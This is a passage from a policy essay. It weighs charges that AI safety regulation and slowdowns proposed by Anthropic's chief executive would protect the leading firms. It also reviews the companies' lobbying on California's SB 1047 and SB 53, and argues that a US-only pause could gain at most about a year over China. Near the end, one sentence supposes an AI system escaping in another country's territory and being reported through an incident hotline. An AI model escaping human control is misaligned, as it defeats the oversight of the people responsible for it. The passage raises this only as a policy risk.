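The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, told the agencies' inquiry that the central question is whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. That test would allow much joint research, but a pause would be unlikely to pass it unless the agencies counted a lower risk of disaster as a benefit to consumers.

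### The charge that safety rules protect the leaders

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that the leading companies would be asking the government both to keep newcomers out and to let established firms cooperate. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar accusation, though he also has an interest because he competes with the companies he was criticising.

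The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich companies could afford to comply with strict rules. Arithmetic supports part of this argument, since a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's at its latest annual rate. SB 53 avoids this problem for companies below its threshold but not for those just above it.

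Safety laws could hurt open-weight developers more than others. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's ideas to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for cheap copies. In June, Amodei had called for the government to be able to block dangerous deployments, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. If an open-weight model failed a safety test because users can strip out its safeguards, Anthropic would lose a cheap competitor, but the test might still be reasonable if the model could help someone build a weapon.

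How much a slowdown protects the leaders depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on a capability scale and a newcomer's scores 80. If the law forbids anyone to exceed 100 without better safeguards, the leader has to stop while the newcomer catches up. If the law instead lets each company improve by at most 10 points a year, the newcomer stays 20 points behind, however good its ideas are. Amodei's November outline contains both capability thresholds and speed limits, so critics have reason to look closely at the details. But his speed limits target full recursive self-improvement, which only companies with very capable models could attempt, so they would restrain the leaders first.

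Other critics want stronger government control but object to companies designing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself while Anthropic is winning. One reason for doubt is that companies can pay their own evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture has a lot to lose by displeasing its client, as the New York garages did.

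Some opponents say that regulation would stifle the industry. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Airlines are one example.

A rule that helps an established company can also protect the public, so it may be a good rule even if the company supports it out of self-interest. That self-interest is still a reason to have someone other than the company write the details.

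### What companies ask for and what they lobby against

Companies that ask for regulation in general have often resisted particular bills. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. OpenAI opposed it. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says that Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it only hedged support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that "we are not certain of this". Legislators had by then amended the bill, partly in response to Anthropic's suggestions, so the company changed its position partly because the bill had changed. The governor vetoed the bill.

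SB 53, which Anthropic supported the next year, requires less. It mainly makes large developers publish their existing safety practices and keep following them. Anthropic's support therefore shows that it would accept legal enforcement of its own promises, which is more than some rivals wanted, but not that it would accept limits written by others. Its 2026 proposals go much further. A better test will come when a legislature turns one of them into a bill that would cost the company money.

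OpenAI's record looks less consistent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, accused the company of working to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, so he has fought the industry over this before. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, answered a more general criticism by saying that the country had no policy and he would prefer it to have one.

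OpenAI could oppose a state audit and favour a national rule without contradicting itself, because companies dislike following different rules in each state. Anthropic says it also prefers a uniform federal standard, but Amodei wrote that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, and backed the Californian bill. When no federal law is in sight, a company that opposes state laws because it prefers a federal one gets several years without either.

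### How far an American slowdown could go

The Trump administration opposed slowing down even before Amodei published his September plan. Axios reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said "We can't pause" a few days earlier, arguing that the Chinese would not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump then rejected the plan, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* newspaper described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and keep China out of global AI governance, so each side could cite the other's refusal as a reason for its own.

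Amodei's estimates suggest that the United States could gain roughly a year at most by slowing down alone. He thinks that slowing down would greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels. He also says that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, the Americans could delay their work by at most six to twelve months before losing their lead, whether they paused completely or worked at half speed for one to two years. Even the longest delay would only reach the low end of what Amodei wants.

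The limit is not fixed, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would probably slow down somewhat if those models improved more slowly. Thezvi thinks that what matters is how fast China could push the frontier forward by itself, and that the American lead is larger by that measure. Amodei would also keep restricting exports of advanced chips. This is the only part of his plan that restrains Chinese developers without their consent, but it also helps American companies stay ahead and gives China a reason to distrust the rest of it.

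Chip controls don't affect a model that is already on the internet. A regulator with no authority over a foreign open-weight developer could still forbid domestic companies to host the developer's model for customers if it had failed a safety test. Most businesses then wouldn't use the model, because they rent models from such companies instead of running their own. A criminal group could still download it and run it on its own machines.

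By November, the United States and China had taken steps towards an incident hotline, which Amodei welcomed. Through a hotline, one government could learn that an AI system had escaped in the other's territory. It wouldn't commit either country to test a model, delay a launch or slow down.
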